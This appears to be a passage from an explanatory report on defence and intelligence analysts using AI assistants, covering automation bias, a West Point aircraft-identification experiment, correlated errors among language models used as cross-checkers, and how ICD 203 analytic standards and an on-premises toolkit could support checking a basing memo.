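An analyst can catch many of these errors by checking, but people who work with a reliable machine tend to check less, which is known as automation bias. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns about the effect of this bias on intelligence work. Pfaff writes that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that colleagues who share the results may spread an illusion of understanding.

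There is little direct evidence about security professionals. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports one of the few experiments, with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Each cadet had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers compared the results with those of 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age, who did the same task in an earlier survey.

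| In rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two rows cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The third covers only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups, so it gives a better idea of the danger. The second row is harder to interpret because it counts anyone who kept their first answer, and Kahn and colleagues could not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own judgement.

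The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the experiment does not prove it. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. Cadets also had a professional reason to take the task seriously. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that their training is probably not representative of the wider military. The comparison group came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which reports that survey, found that people with a little knowledge of AI were more prone to automation bias than those with a lot. A short introductory course might therefore do more harm than good.

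Identifying aircraft also differs from reading a memo. The cadets could see the evidence and compare it with a guide, but the basing analyst would have to open a 200-page survey to find the missing condition, which takes longer and is easier to put off.

More accurate models may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people missed more errors when their software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Few analysts will read the hundredth lease themselves if the assistant has been right about the first 99.

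Excessive distrust can be just as harmful. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's computer. A basing team that ignored the assistant's accurate warning about flooding at Site B would make the same kind of mistake. As well as being told to be sceptical, analysts therefore need to know which of the assistant's claims they have to check and have time to check them.

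### Whether a second model helps

Having a second model check the first would save the analysts time. How much protection it gives depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers 10% of yes-or-no questions about the basing files wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the questions. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is

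*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the error rate. With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%. Over 1,000 questions, the difference looks like this:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the first model | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that a disagreement exposes | 90 | 45 |
| Errors on which both models agree | 10 | 55 |
| False alarms, where only the second model is wrong | 90 | 45 |

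The second model is still useful in the correlated case because it exposes nearly half the errors. But an analyst who treats agreement as proof will accept 55 false statements instead of 10.

Published measurements suggest that shared errors are common, although most of them measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is slightly different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on standard tests. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on more than 99%, although the companies have announced no connection between them. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing a weak checker with a better one would reduce the total number of mistakes, but the remaining mistakes would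 be more likely to match.

Adding more models may not solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weak models in the vote may account for part of that gap. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model got right.

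A model that reviews another's answer, instead of producing its own, has a similar weakness. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models more readily adopt another system's errors when those errors resemble their own. The damage depends on two things, the first system's error rate and the chance that the reviewer accepts each error:

errors that get through = error rate × average chance of acceptance

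Suppose the first model gets 10% of its answers wrong. If the reviewer would never make those errors itself and accepts one in ten of them, 1% of all answers are wrong but approved. If the reviewer would make the same errors and accepts six in ten of them, that share rises to 6%, even though the first model is just as accurate.

Even two models with nothing in common would make the same mistake if they both relied on the same false survey. The basing team would get a more independent check by calling an engineer who has walked the runway. A second model would be more useful for searching the files for evidence against the draft. It might find a letter about the delayed funding for an analyst to read.

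### Analytic standards and the basing memo

US intelligence agencies had rules for judging analysis long before they used language models. The Director of National Intelligence first issued Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007, after the agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It sets standards for reasoning, and its companion, Directive 206, requires analysts to cite their sources so that readers can trace and judge them. The directives do not bind a defence policy team, but it could adopt them. The table applies some of the main requirements to the basing memo.

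| What the standards ask for | How a model's draft can fail | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality of the sources | It gives a survey and an anonymous web page equal weight | Record who wrote each source, when, and how they knew |
| Explain uncertainty | It states that the runway "will reopen in March" | Give a likelihood on the directive's scale, where "likely" means 55% to 80% |
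| Separate evidence from assumptions and judgements | It runs the survey's figure and its own inference together | Mark which sentences come from a document and which from an analyst |
| Consider alternatives | It argues smoothly for one site | Have someone write the best case for the runner-up |
| Explain any change of judgement | A new version of the model ranks the sites differently | Keep the old output and find the fact or assumption that changed |

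Software can do part of this work without sending the files to a vendor. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has an open-source toolkit, OnPrem.LLM, that can run on an organisation's own computers, including ones with no outside connection. In *Generative AI for FFRDCs*, Maiya (2025) describes how the toolkit answers questions with citations to the source documents, or applies one instruction to every passage in a collection and exports the results to a spreadsheet. Maiya recommends checking the output against the input automatically, then having a subject expert review it.

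Maiya, who built the toolkit, demonstrates it on public documents such as the annual defence act but reports no error rates. The toolkit can send text to commercial cloud models, so installing it does not guarantee that the files stay on site. But going through every passage suits the basing study better than an ordinary search, which returns only the closest matches and could miss the one letter that mentions the funding.

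The team could start by agreeing on its criteria and their weights before anyone sees the assistant's ranking. At least one analyst should also write down a provisional judgement beforehand, since it is hard to form an independent view after reading a persuasive draft. The assistant would then extract every statement about cost, repairs, legal terms and local politics into a table, with the exact passage and file beside each one. Ordinary code would check that each passage appears word for word in the file.

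A person would still have to read the passages. A memo might rest on 300 statements, which would take 50 hours to check at ten minutes each, so the team needs to find the ones that matter most. Suppose Site B scores 74 out of 100 and Site A scores 71, with readiness counting for 40% of the total. If Site B's readiness score fell from 80 to 70, its total would drop by four points and Site A would win. The runway date can therefore change the recommendation, so someone should read the survey in full and call the engineer who wrote it. Correcting a misquoted hotel price near Site C can wait, because that site is far behind on every measure.

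The memo should also record which model the team used, its version and settings, and its system prompt if the vendor discloses it. If the vendor later admits to an error like xAI's, the team can work out whether it affected the advice the minister received.
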